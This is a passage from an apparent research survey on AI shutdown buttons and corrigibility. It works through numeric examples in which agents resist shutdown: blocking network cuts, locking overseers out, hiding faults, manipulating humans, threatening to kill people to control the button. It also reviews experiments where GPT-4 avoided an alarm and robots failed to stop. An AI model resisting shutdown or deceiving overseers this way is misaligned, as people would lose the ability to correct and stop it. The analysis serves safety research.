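The equipment that carries a signal can also be at risk inside the computer. Holtman considers an agent whose reward comes from a sensor that counts paperclips and sends the count to input registers, which are small stores of memory. The agent maximises the number in the registers, which it can do by making paperclips, tampering with the sensor or writing to the registers directly. It is mostly indifferent to the hardware between its input and output registers, so it might push that hardware aside to reach the registers, wrecking the software that reads the stop button. The ceiling on expected reward would halt the agent if it foresaw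 a very large gain from this, but a small gain, such as from 10 to 10.3, could stay under the ceiling.

### A second way to stop the agent

Holding the button fixed did not keep the agent from blocking typed messages, and the same goes for any other way of stopping it. Suppose the operators may also cut its network access, with probability 0.3, in which case it earns nothing. The agent can block the cut at a cost of 1. The designer has applied do(H=1) to the button and forgotten about the network:

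- work and leave the network alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
- block the cut, then work: 10 − 1 = 9

The agent is indifferent to the button, and it blocks the cut. The penalty k makes no difference, because the shutdown term depends only on whether everything halts after a press, and everything still halts. The interlock agent also compares 7 with 9, since its planning world removes only the halting that follows from its operating mode. Blocking is worthwhile whenever it loses the agent less than 3 points, the expected loss from a cut.

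Utility indifference gives the same scores if the operators' reasons for cutting the network have nothing to do with the button. Suppose instead that an emergency arises with probability 0.4. The overseer always presses the button in an emergency, and the operators cut the network in three emergencies out of four and never otherwise, so the overall chance of a cut is still 0.3. Utility indifference scores the task only in cases where no press is observed, and those cases have no emergency and no cut. Working therefore scores 10, and the agent leaves the network alone. Setting H to 1 by intervention does not change the probability of an emergency, so the causally indifferent agent still expects a cut with probability 0.3 and blocks it.

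In this version, observing H protects the second route, but setting H does not. The protection disappears if the operators use the network switch as a backup for when the button fails. A backup cut happens only when no press has registered, so under utility indifference it counts as a loss that the agent should avoid.

Giving each route its own variable is a more dependable repair. If the planning model sets both the button and the network switch to "not requested", working scores 10 again and blocking the cut scores 9. For k to protect the network switch as well, the objective must include a further shutdown term in which the operators cut the network. The designer then has to list every route in advance, which is feasible for a factory with two switches but much harder in Thorstad's version of the problem, where a shutdown request can arrive in any form.

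### How a learner acquires a proxy

In these cases the designer chose the variable, but if an agent learns when to stop from examples, its training determines the variable. A proxy is a variable that was correlated with the stop signal in the past but is not the signal itself.

Suppose a lamp on the control panel lights up whenever someone presses the stop button. During training, overseers stop the agent a thousand times, and the lamp works every time. An agent that halts when the lamp lights makes the same choices as one that halts when someone presses the button, so both get the same reward. Training therefore doesn't favour either rule, and the agent may well learn to respond to whichever event is easier to detect.

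A few counterexamples may not be enough to change this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended one. The paper calls a training situation "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy there can lose a substantial amount of the intended reward.

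Let α be the share of distinguishing situations in training, and scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1. In practice, training finds a policy whose average reward is within a small ε of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses reward only in distinguishing situations, and at most 1 in each, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with this policy. Suppose the lamp fails in 0.5% of training episodes and training stops within 1% of the best score. An agent that follows the lamp meets this threshold even if it ignores the overseer every time the lamp fails.

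The theorem shows only that training can produce an agent that follows the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by training agents in three kinds of simulated maze. In one, a mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". They varied the share of distinguishing mazes, in which the proxy and the real goal call for different behaviour, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes, agents followed the proxy until the share of distinguishing mazes reached about 10% in two of the environments and about 1% in the third. We can infer little from these small grid worlds about the share needed for a stop button, but the results show that agents can still learn a proxy when a few of their training examples distinguish it from the goal.

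### Causal confusion

An agent that learns by copying recorded actions can acquire a proxy without having any goal. The classic account, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), describes two hypothetical driving systems trained on the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the other sees only the road. Both fit the recordings well, but the system that sees the dashboard drives badly because it has learned to brake only when the brake light is on. Braking causes the light to come on, so the light stays off until the system brakes.

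De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to what the learner could see in several standard control tasks and Atari games. Learners with this information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or failed completely. In Pong, the learner that saw the previous action predicted the expert's held-out actions better but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a photorealistic video game, where access to the car's past positions improved predictions of the expert's actions but cut the distance driven from about 269 to 145 and roughly doubled the number of collisions. Low error on recorded data is therefore poor evidence that a learner has found the right cue.

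A robot that learns to stop from recordings could make almost the same mistake as the one with the brake light. If the recordings show a "halted" indicator that lights up when the robot stops, the robot may learn to stop when the indicator is lit. It would then ignore the overseer's request, because the indicator lights up only after the robot has stopped.

Researchers still find such errors in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a food-packing task in which every training episode began with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one burger and then the fries. When the researchers started an episode with only one burger, the models skipped it and went for the fries. They had learned to treat "one burger remaining" as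 the sign that the first step was done. In another task, one model almost always picked up the wrong object when asked for the red one, because "red" had coincided with a downward movement in training but the red object was now at the top.

Several experiments from late 2026 bear more directly on stopping. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six trained models an empty instruction, and the robot started moving in every episode. They then fine-tuned a model to keep the robot still unless it had a real task. The fine-tuned model no longer completed tasks nobody had asked for, but it did not reliably keep the robot still.

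Stopping a task already under way seems harder. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) reports a test with models trained not to turn on a stove. Some of them left it off when they controlled the robot from the start. When the researchers let the original model begin the task before handing over control, these same models turned on the stove in nearly all episodes after an early handover and in all episodes after a later one. In another test, some models abandoned the task but dropped the bottle the robot was holding. *DeRail* (2026) describes a model explicitly trained on the instruction "remain still". When the researchers switched to that instruction in the middle of ten different tasks, the robot still moved substantially, even though they had discarded the remaining movements from the old plan.

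*Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) gives a plausible reason why changing an instruction mid-task has little effect. The instruction becomes redundant as the task unfolds. When an arm is halfway to the stove with its hand open for the knob, a model can predict the demonstrator's next movement from the scene without reading the instruction. The scene has become a proxy for the instruction. The paper proves that static imitation cannot detect this problem.

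Researchers do not all agree on what to call these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some blame a change in the situations the learner meets, rather than confusion about causes. For a stop signal the two descriptions largely overlap, because the proxy does no harm until the agent meets a situation where the proxy no longer matches the signal. The paper also finds that no fix for one version of the problem has been shown to work on another, and describes all versions of the problem as unsolved.

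### What an agent does with a proxy

The robots that kept moving ignored a real shutdown signal. An agent that halts when the lamp lights would also ignore one if the bulb burned out.

The opposite error is to stop when nobody has asked. The lamp-following agent halts if an electrician tests the bulb. In a known case from driving, a system that can see its own speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped, so it may fail to set off again. False stops are usually less harmful than missed ones, which is why Holtman was willing to accept a few caused by rocks. But anyone who can light the lamp can also stop the agent.

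An agent that plans may instead act on the proxy. Suppose that in training, the overseer always walked into the control room before pressing the button, and the agent's model now represents the overseer's entry as what halts it. The designer, however, has applied do(H=1) to the button. The agent expects an entry with probability 0.4, so working with the door unlocked has an expected score of 6. If it locks the door first, it loses 1 point but raises its expected score to 9, so it locks the door. The agent is still indifferent to the button, but the locked door prevents anyone from reaching it.

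The harm from intervening on a proxy depends on where the proxy sits in the causal chain. The overseer's entry comes before the press, so blocking the entry blocks the real signal. If the agent believed the lamp halts it, it would give up 1 point to cover the lamp, but a press would still halt it through the cable.

A proxy can also mislead the designer. Suppose the designer searches the agent's learned model for the variable that represents the stop signal, finds one that matches every recorded press, and fixes it, but that variable represents the lamp. If the model correctly represents the press as causing both the light and the halt, then fixing the lamp at "off" doesn't prevent the press from causing the halt. The agent therefore compares 6 with 9 and disables the button.

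If the model wrongly represents the lamp as the cause of the halt, the same intervention seems to work. The agent expects 10 from working and leaves the button alone. Then the bulb fails, and a press halts the agent anyway. The agent corrects its model, the scores go back to 6 and 9, and the incentive returns. The design depended on a mistake that the agent could unlearn without changing the concepts it uses to describe the world. Testing the agent before the bulb failed would not have revealed the problem.

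### Lang's proposed test

Leon Lang proposed an experiment that would show whether an agent trained to obey a stop signal would later avoid receiving it. The signal is an alarm sound, and the agent moves around a simple grid world. The experiment has three phases:

1. The agent learns how its world works, including the fact that earplugs permanently keep it from hearing the alarm.
2. It learns to reach goals. The alarm sounds at random times, and the agent loses reward for doing anything except standing still while it can hear the alarm. It has no access to earplugs in this phase.
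3. It pursues a goal with earplugs available. The question is whether it puts them in before setting off.

In this setup, the agent learns to stop when it hears the alarm, which is only one step between the overseer's decision and the halt. Standing still delays the goal, so an agent that plans ahead could gain by blocking the sound. Lang also suggested running the third phase without a goal. Less frequent use of earplugs in that phase would indicate that the agent used them to reach the goal sooner. Varying the reward for the goal should reveal a point at which earplugs become worthwhile.

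Lang was unsure how the agent would generalise, since it would never have had both a goal and earplugs while learning to obey. It might, for instance, stop valuing the goal in that unfamiliar situation.

Nobody appears to have published results from the experiment in this form. Van der Weij and Lermen (2023) explain in *Exploring language model behaviours for shutdown avoidance* that a group Lang mentored took up the idea but switched to language models. The group described the alarm and the earplugs to GPT-4 in text and told it to act as a capable, goal-directed agent. It tried to use the earplugs in all ten runs of the basic scenario. In a variation where a person came in and asked it to stay still so they could turn it off, it refused in all ten runs.

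The prompts made earplugs the best move, since skipping the inspection that followed an alarm had no consequences. The results therefore show that GPT-4 could work out how to avoid a stop signal, and would do so in a role that called for it. They do not show a goal overriding a trained habit of stopping, because GPT-4 had not been trained on the alarm. Van der Weij and Lermen acknowledge that they had not found a way to demonstrate a model evading a stopping behavior it had learned, and suggest fine-tuning a model to stop at a special token as a next step.

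### Data that separates the signal from the proxy

To tell the button press from the lamp, a learner needs both kinds of example in which they disagree. Examples where the button is pressed, the lamp stays dark and the agent has to stop rule out "halt when the lamp lights" but not "halt on either". Examples where the lamp lights without a press and the agent has to carry on rule out "halt on either" but not "halt only on both". With both kinds in the training data, the only one of these rules that still fits is "halt on the press".

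Sending the stop signal at random times, as in Lang's design, separates it from whatever used to come before it. The overseer's walk into the control room no longer predicts a stop if half the stops come from a timer. But random timing doesn't separate the signal from the lamp, which still lights up after every press. Separating them requires disconnecting the lamp in some episodes and switching it on without a press in others. De Haan and colleagues recommend the same approach for the brake light. If an experimenter sets the light and the expert's braking does not change, the light is not a cause of braking.

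Their efficient method starts with a learner that can follow any of the 2^n combinations of n possible cues. Each combination gives a different policy, and the method asks the expert what to do only in the situations where these policies disagree most. It resolved the confusion with far fewer questions than a standard method that keeps asking the expert about situations the learner reaches. For the stop button, asking what to do when the lamp is lit but the button is untouched would teach the learner more than another thousand ordinary presses.

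Engineers can also rebalance the data they have, if they correctly identify what went wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf sideways, or vertically if another book lay on top. In training, a white background had coincided with sideways pulls. The robot relied on the background and succeeded only 44% of the time. A method that traced the failures to the demonstrations responsible raised the success rate to 84%. Another method attributed the failures to the book on top, which was the cue the robot should have used.

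A designer may not have thought of the lamp. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods that do not require the designer to know the proxy. An automated adversary selects the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that runs to the corner falls short wherever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary picks more of those mazes. In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, all the versions they tried avoided the proxy when distinguishing mazes made up 1% of those available, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest version, which could calculate the best possible score exactly, worked at every share above zero. When that score had to be estimated, the adversary did worse than ordinary training in the most complex environment. The adversary also had no distinguishing mazes to select if none were available and it could not create any.

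The method also assumes that the reward is right in unusual cases. For a stop button, people have to decide beforehand how the agent should respond in those cases. An example with a rock on the button is one where the agent must stop under Holtman's rule, but one where it should carry on if H stands for the overseer's decision.

The robot experiments suggest that the examples also need to cover every stage of a task, since models that held back at the start still finished what another model had begun. Examples involving the button itself are the hardest to supply, because to learn that the overseer's request matters even when the button doesn't work, the agent must sometimes train with a disconnected button, and it then also learns what disconnecting the button does.

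## Influence on overseers through channels the model leaves out

A designer can attach H to the right signal and still forget that people decide whether to send it. The agent can talk to those people, impress them or mislead them. If this influence affects the reward only through H, an indifferent agent's model can be wrong about it without causing harm.

Suppose a friendly chat reduces the agent's reward by 1 point and lowers the probability of a press from 0.4 to 0.1. An ordinary reward maximiser scores chatting at 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 and working at 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it chats. Under do(H=1), chatting scores 9 and working scores 10. These scores stay the same if the agent's model lacks the arrow from chatting to H, because the intervention removes every arrow into H, whether or not the model includes it.

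Harmful influence can still arise in three ways. Overseers may affect the reward by some route other than H, which gives the agent a reason to influence what they know. The agent may change what overseers know or want as a side effect of actions that increase its reward for other reasons. And if the designer replaces H with a realistic forecast instead of a constant, the agent's actions may shift the forecast.

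### Overseers who do more than press a button

Suppose the agent's work has a fault. The overseer notices it with probability 0.5, and an overseer who notices it accepts only half the work, which cuts the payoff from 10 to 5. The agent can hide the fault at a cost of 1. Under do(H=1), its options score as follows:

- leave the fault visible: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5
- hide the fault: 10 − 1 = 9

So the agent hides the fault and would do so at any cost below 2.5. As with the network switch, the penalty k does not help, and the interlock agent compares the same two numbers.

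In reality, an overseer who notices the fault may also press the button, say with probability 0.6. Leaving the fault visible then leads to a justified stop with probability 0.3, and hiding it reduces that probability to 0. The agent hides the fault to protect its payoff from a cut, but doing so also removes the overseer's reason to press the button, even though nothing in the agent's score rewards avoiding the stop.

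Utility indifference, which counts only cases without a press, does somewhat better here. If overseers press almost only when they notice a fault, leaving the fault visible scores about 8.6, still below the 9 for hiding it. But if they press in more than three quarters of the cases where they notice the fault, leaving it visible scores higher.

The agent's model may be entirely correct in this example. The problem is in the intervention, which cuts the arrow from the overseer's knowledge to H but leaves the arrow from that knowledge to the reward. A designer who had drawn the overseer's knowledge as a variable could have used the graphical criterion to find the problem. An agent with a poorer model, in which overseers never notice faults, would score honest work at 10 and have no reason to hide anything. Teaching the agent more about people can therefore give it an incentive to hide faults.

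Holtman describes a more extreme case, in which an interlock agent is rewarded for making paperclips. The agent has no direct reason to guard the button, but its planning world also contains models of people. If the learning system has learned how people think, the modelled people will give in to threats more readily when they cannot reach the button. The agent's best plan may then be to block access to the button and threaten to kill everyone unless they help make paperclips. Holtman calls this an indirect incentive to control the button.

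Whether the agent tries this depends on how likely it thinks it is to reach the button before the overseers do. Suppose ordinary work scores 10, successful coercion 20 and a failed attempt 5. The agent then attempts coercion if it estimates its chance of winning the race at more than one third. Holtman's ceiling on expected reward can prevent this by halting the agent before its first step. With the ceiling at 15, the agent halts if its estimate exceeds two thirds. If its estimate is between one third and two thirds, the ceiling does not stop the attempt.

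Holtman advises real overseers to watch for any move to block the button and to press it first. If the agent's model predicts that they will always press it in time, the agent has no incentive to block it. Designers who can read and edit the planning world could also give the modelled people weapons or allies that real people lack, so that the agent underestimates its chances of success. Holtman warns that this edit could make the agent with the input terminal more dangerous.

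### Vigilant overseers

Carey and Everitt's chatbot shows the same problem without any threats. Its training rewards it for the time a person spends talking to it, and it can shape the conversation to keep people talking when they would be better off stopping. For the person to stay in control, the chatbot must follow their instruction and must not inappropriately influence their decision to give one. Obedience meets only the first requirement, and do(H=0) takes the instruction as given.

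For the decision itself, they define vigilance. Let U be the human's utility and U_{S=0} what it would be if the agent shut down. A human is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever

E[U | what they can observe] < E[U_{S=0} | what they can observe].

Vigilance allows unnecessary shutdown requests, so someone who always presses the button is vigilant. The expectations use the agent's actual policy, whether or not the human knows that policy.

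This last detail matters when an agent hides faults. Suppose it hides every fault, so all jobs look alike, and a sound job is worth 5 to the overseer, a faulty one −20, and shutting down 0. If one job in ten is faulty, the average job is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5, and an overseer who never presses the button counts as vigilant even though faulty jobs go through. If three in ten are faulty, the average is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5, and a vigilant overseer would have to stop every job. An overseer who trusted the agent and let the jobs through would not count as vigilant, despite having overlooked nothing visible. Carey and Everitt note that more information about the agent's policy lets people remain vigilant with fewer requests.

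Vigilance and obedience alone do not guarantee a good outcome, because an agent can make itself so indispensable that stopping it would be a disaster, and a vigilant overseer would then have no reason to stop it. Carey and Everitt therefore add caution, which requires that shutting the agent down leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0. They prove that the human benefits if all three conditions hold. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever it would be better, and an obedient agent complies, so the human does at least as well as under shutdown, where caution keeps expected utility from being negative.

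Vigilance also does not rule out all manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human need not object if letting it continue is still better on balance than stopping it.

Indifference does not establish that the human is vigilant, so Carey and Everitt's theorems on utility indifference and causal indifference assume separately that the policies these methods select keep the human so. They call this a bridging assumption. An arrow from the agent's conduct to the overseer's judgement leaves both methods indifferent to H but can make the bridging assumption false. Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that requires vigilance directly.

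### Influence as a side effect

In the counterexample, a human wants the agent to shut down in half of all cases and, if left alone, requests shutdown in exactly those cases. The agent can first manipulate the human, who may then fail to ask. The ordinary task reward is 1 for continuing to run, plus a bonus γ for manipulating, and a small γ is enough for the counterexample to work.

Under do(H=1), manipulating scores 1 + γ and leaving the human alone scores 1. The agent therefore manipulates for any γ above 0, and then obeys whatever request it gets. Utility indifference selects the same policy. The human's average utility is −1/4, worse than if the agent had shut down.

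The bonus might come from something as ordinary as saved time. Suppose a polished summary is quicker to write than a clear report that lists every problem, and this raises the agent's payoff from 10 to 10.1. With the summary, the overseer notices a fault with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5. Assume this time that the overseer can respond only by pressing the button, so the agent loses nothing under do(H=1) when the overseer notices. The agent still chooses the summary for the extra 0.1. Justified stops become less than half as likely, even though the agent didn't raise its score by making the overseer less informed.

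*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) introduces the term "impact incentive" for such effects. An agent has an impact incentive over a variable if every optimal policy shifts that variable, on average, by more than some threshold from its value under a chosen baseline policy. The graphical test is much easier to meet than the test for a control incentive. A diagram permits an impact incentive whenever both the variable and the utility are downstream of the agent's decision, even if no path runs from the variable to the utility. Cutting the arrow from the overseer's knowledge to the reward therefore removes the control incentive over that knowledge but leaves the possibility of an impact incentive.

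A system can influence something it has no incentive to control. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives the example of a recommender that could get the most clicks by showing a panda post first, because that post changes the user's opinion in a way that makes later panda posts more popular. Once a designer removes the incentive to control opinion, the recommender ignores this effect and shows cat posts instead, even though manipulating the user would get more clicks. But the causal diagram still has an arrow from the posts to the user's opinion, so the cat posts may change it too.

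Whether an influence counts as a side effect can also depend on how someone draws the diagram. Carey gives an example, credited to Paul Christiano, of a learning system that estimates the long-run reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram treats the whole system as an agent pursuing reward, the system may have a control incentive over the future state of its environment, but if it treats only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the effect on the future state becomes a side effect. The machine is the same in both cases, so any harmful influence may be just as finely tuned to the objective. The absence of a control incentive in a diagram is therefore less reassuring if a different choice of variables would produce one.

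### Path-specific objectives

A designer can extend the treatment of H to the overseer's state of mind. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the state of the world into a robust part and a delicate part. Delicate state is subtle, meaning it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Nobody can say exactly which beliefs a recommender should produce, and a recommender that tried to produce particular ones would be dangerous.

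State can be subtle because its values may have no ethical ranking, or because the designers may not trust themselves to write one down. The state may also be the physical machinery that computes the reward, in which case the designers can't rely on the reward to penalize an agent for altering that machinery. Rewarding the agent for changing the state may be illegal, as when the state is an asset's price, or may upset a deliberate division of roles, such as the one between judges and politicians.

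The agent then maximises only the effect of its actions that does not pass through the delicate state. Let a be the action it is considering, ā a default action, and Z(ā) the values the delicate state would take after the default action. The agent chooses a to maximise

E[U(a, Z(ā))],

where everything except the delicate state responds to a. In the concealment example, let the overseer's knowledge of the fault be delicate and let the default be to leave the fault visible. The overseer then learns of the fault with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does, so leaving it visible scores 7.5 and hiding it scores 7.5 − 1 = 6.5. The agent no longer hides it.

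It no longer has a reason to fix the fault for the overseer's sake either. Suppose a repair costs 2 and distracting the overseer costs 1. The choice of delicate variable changes the scores considerably:

| Delicate variable | Leave visible | Hide fault | Distract overseer | Repair fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| The overseer's attention | 7.5 | 9 | 6.5 | 8 |
| The overseer's knowledge of the fault | 7.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

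Protecting the overseer's attention removes the agent's reason to distract the overseer but not its reason to hide the fault. Protecting the overseer's knowledge removes both reasons, but the agent then scores a repaired job as if the overseer might still find the fault. Repair is not the best option in any row. Farquhar and colleagues list the choice of variables among the method's practical difficulties and call the decision about what is delicate a complicated ethical one. Carey and Everitt observe that causal indifference gives an agent no incentive to inform the human properly.

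There are three suggested ways to choose the substituted value. A policy baseline simulates a trustworthy policy and uses the delicate state that would result. A state baseline uses a rule for how that state normally changes. The simplest option holds the state at its present value, which is reasonable if the state changes little. With any of these, the substituted value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the control incentive returns.

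A stop signal could fail this test if a designer wanted the planning model to use a realistic press rate. Suppose an agent works for two days, and each day's planning model uses the press rate recorded the day before. The current rate is 0.4, and the agent can give up 1 point to keep today's presses from being recorded.

- leave the button alone: 6 today + 6 tomorrow = 12
- block today's presses: 5 today + 10 tomorrow = 15

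The agent blocks the presses to lower tomorrow's substituted rate. If the designer had frozen the rate at 0.4 for both days, the scores would have been 12 and 11. The constants in do(H=1) and do(H=0) avoid this problem because the agent cannot change them.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent that plans with the person's position held fixed takes the long path, but if it sometimes acts at random and pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path. Fixing delicate state at its present value stops the agent from deliberately changing that state to its advantage, but not from exploiting a change that has already happened. Similarly,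 an agent might not try to send the overseer out of the room but still act differently once the overseer had left.

### Why experiments cannot settle the baseline

Estimating Z(ā) is difficult when the agent acts over more than one step. Suppose Monday's work affects both how much the agent can do on Tuesday and how much the overseer trusts it that day. If trust is delicate, the objective requires Tuesday's payoff given the work the agent actually did on Monday and the trust the overseer would have had after seeing the default work instead. An experiment that varies only what the agent does can't produce this combination, because Monday's work has a single result for each overseer, and that result affects both the payoff and the trust.

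Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl showing that even unlimited experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect when some intermediate variable affects the outcome along both a path the designer keeps and a path the designer blocks. In their setting, path-specific effects over more than one step generally have this structure. To estimate them, the designer needs either a simulator, which can run the same random events under both actions, or further assumptions.

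A poor estimate does not by itself restore the control incentive. In the concealment example, if the designer wrongly assumes that the overseer never notices faults, leaving the fault visible scores 10 and hiding it scores 9. The agent still leaves it visible, though it now overestimates what the job will earn. But someone has to supply the estimate, and the agent may not have a good one. Richens and Everitt's theorem, described earlier, suggests that capable agents learn the effects of their interventions. Carey points out that the theorem gives less reason to expect them to answer questions that combine two incompatible worlds.

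### When ordinary behaviour changes the overseer

Removing a control incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state can withstand unintended influence, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a delicate but stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions.

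One bad outcome from ordinary behaviour shows that a state is unstable, but stability is hard to prove. Some behaviour can always damage a manipulable state, so stability depends on how likely an agent is to find that behaviour while pursuing something else. For example, a recommender can radicalise users without aiming to if the content that most interests them also radicalises them.

The researchers tested this in a simulated recommender system borrowed from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Neural networks recommended articles and earned a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became slightly more interested in whatever they saw. Training ran for 2,000 steps, and every ten steps copies of the best networks replaced the worst. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty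 as robust, because they thought a service may earn loyalty by being good but should not try to change tastes. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

All three ways of choosing the baseline reduced preference drift compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. The recommendations stayed about as accurate, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random, because seeing an article made users like its topic more.

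Accuracy itself added to the drift, since an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often. Krueger and colleagues had proposed moving the recommenders between groups of users as a remedy. This slowed both learning and drift at first, but later it made the recommendations more accurate, and preferences drifted further. Because the simulation assumes that exposure changes taste, it cannot be used to estimate how much real users would change. It does show that removing the incentive to influence users does not necessarily prevent the influence, even when the designer knows the causal structure exactly.

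An overseer's attention could be unstable in a similar way. Someone who has watched an agent complete hundreds of jobs without trouble may begin to check less carefully. This can happen without the agent aiming for it, and would happen sooner with a more competent agent.

A designer could use an impact measure, which penalises the agent for moving the overseer's opinions away from a baseline. In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues distinguish an agent that tries not to influence people from one that doesn't try to influence them. An impact measure produces the first kind and restores a control incentive, because the agent now gains by keeping opinions near the baseline. The agent might try to stop a user from developing new interests, or stop an overseer from changing their mind for good reasons, perhaps after reading an outside report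 about the agent. Carey considers impact measures more suitable where designers know how the variable should behave and want the agent to defend it against other influences. To meet that condition for an overseer's opinion of the agent, designers would have to decide in advance what the overseer ought to think.

### Undisclosed influence in language models

Current language models shape their advice in ways their users may not see. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The questions ranged from public policy to software engineering, and some concerned how much authority AI systems should have over what people believe.

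Researchers first made each model choose a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side, discuss a hypothetical dilemma, or advise a user who faced the decision. In the hypothetical and advice conversations, the user mentioned leaning towards one answer. When asked to argue for a side, every model argued for either side at nearly full strength, and its arguments showed almost no sign of its own choice.

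On the hypothetical questions, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly when the user leaned against the model's side, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way as the model. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not disclose a view of its own. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed one in 42% of its critical replies, Grok 4.6 in 1%, and Muse Glimmer 30B in none. Two other language models classified the replies, and these figures include a disclosure only where both found one.

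Even a model that mostly follows the user may represent its own position. On policy questions, Ministral 14B adopted the user's lean almost completely, yet a simple classifier trained on its internal activity predicted which side the model had chosen with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. In two of the three models whose internals the researchers could access, pushing that activity in the opposite direction reversed the advice.

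These results do not show which kind of influence is at work. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences between models to training, whether deliberate or not, but do not identify what in the training caused them. Training may have rewarded replies that persuaded users, or the tilt may be a by-product of rewarding something else, such as confident answers. The experiment also measured what the models wrote, not whether anyone changed their mind. Earlier studies they review found that advice from a model can shift people's judgements even when they know its source, but that the effect of ordinary conversation can be too small to detect.

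The comparison between tasks is the most useful part for stop signals. A developer who asked these models to argue for and against a position would have found them even-handed and missed the slant in their answers to users. An overseer deciding whether to stop an agent is more like those users, especially if the agent or another model reports what the agent has been doing. Holding the button fixed in a planning model would not prevent a slanted report, and testing whether the agent can argue for its own shutdown might not detect one.

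## Planning on a model that is false by design

The errors so far were all accidents, such as believing in explosives that did not exist or overlooking a cable. An indifferent agent can also plan on a falsehood that its designer introduced deliberately. Under do(H=1), it chooses its actions as if nobody will press the button, even when its best model of the world puts the probability of a press at 0.4.

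An agent should correct accidental errors in its world model as it gets more evidence. If it also corrected the deliberate error, it would go back to comparing 6 for working against 9 for disabling the button. So it matters where the agent stores the falsehood.

Suppose the designer puts the false model among the agent's beliefs. The agent starts 99.9% sure that nobody ever presses the button, and gives the remaining 0.1% to the hypothesis that someone presses it on 40% of jobs. The first press rules out the favoured hypothesis, so the agent disables the button on the next job.

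Holtman's safety interlock agent keeps the falsehood out of its beliefs. At every step, it builds a new planning world from the current state and what it has learned so far, but leaves out the effect of a button press on halting. Observing more presses would improve its estimate of how often people press the button, but its planning world would still omit that effect.

### One agent or two

Holtman rejects the argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that its interlocks limit its reward and remove them, because the argument treats two agents as one. The task reward belongs to the agent in the planning world, which no interlock ever stops, while the agent in the real world has the interlocks but not that reward. If the real agent must be described as maximising something, Holtman offers a reward function that equals 1 whenever the agent does what its program specifies and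 0 otherwise, which makes the agent perfectly rational when it halts.

Holtman points out that the same construction makes any behaviour rational. It would therefore defend an agent that attacked its operators against the charge of irrationality as well as it defends one that halts. The safety argument depends on how the program is built. A learning system could learn to predict the agent's own behaviour, including its halting, but none of Holtman's designs uses such predictions to build a planning world. If an agent's planning develops during training, the designer cannot point to code that keeps these predictions out of it.

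### The causal stop button

In *Stop button* (2021), the pseudonymous writer tailcalled proposed training an agent on the falsehood, and moving it one link further back, from the button to people's wish to press it. The agent's utility is

B_s + V_f.

V is the designers' original task utility. B is high if someone presses the button and the agent then shuts down, within a minute or so. The subscripts stand for two counterfactual cases. In case s, a person tries to press the button, and in case f, nobody does. The agent is scored on shutting down in case s and on its task in case f.

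If the agent locks the button away, a person who tries to press it fails, and B_s falls. If the agent presses the button itself, the agent also stops working in case f, and V_f falls. Frightening or charming people changes neither term, because each case fixes what people want. This agent therefore has a reason to keep the button within people's reach, unlike an agent whose designer has fixed the press.

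To train such an agent, tailcalled imagined a learned world model in two parts, one for physics and one for people, linked only through people's bodies. Developers could then swap in simulated people, rewarding the agent for B in episodes where the person wants to press the button and for V in episodes where the person does not. The simulated people would have to behave much as real people do, or the agent might fail to recognise a real person's attempt to press the button.

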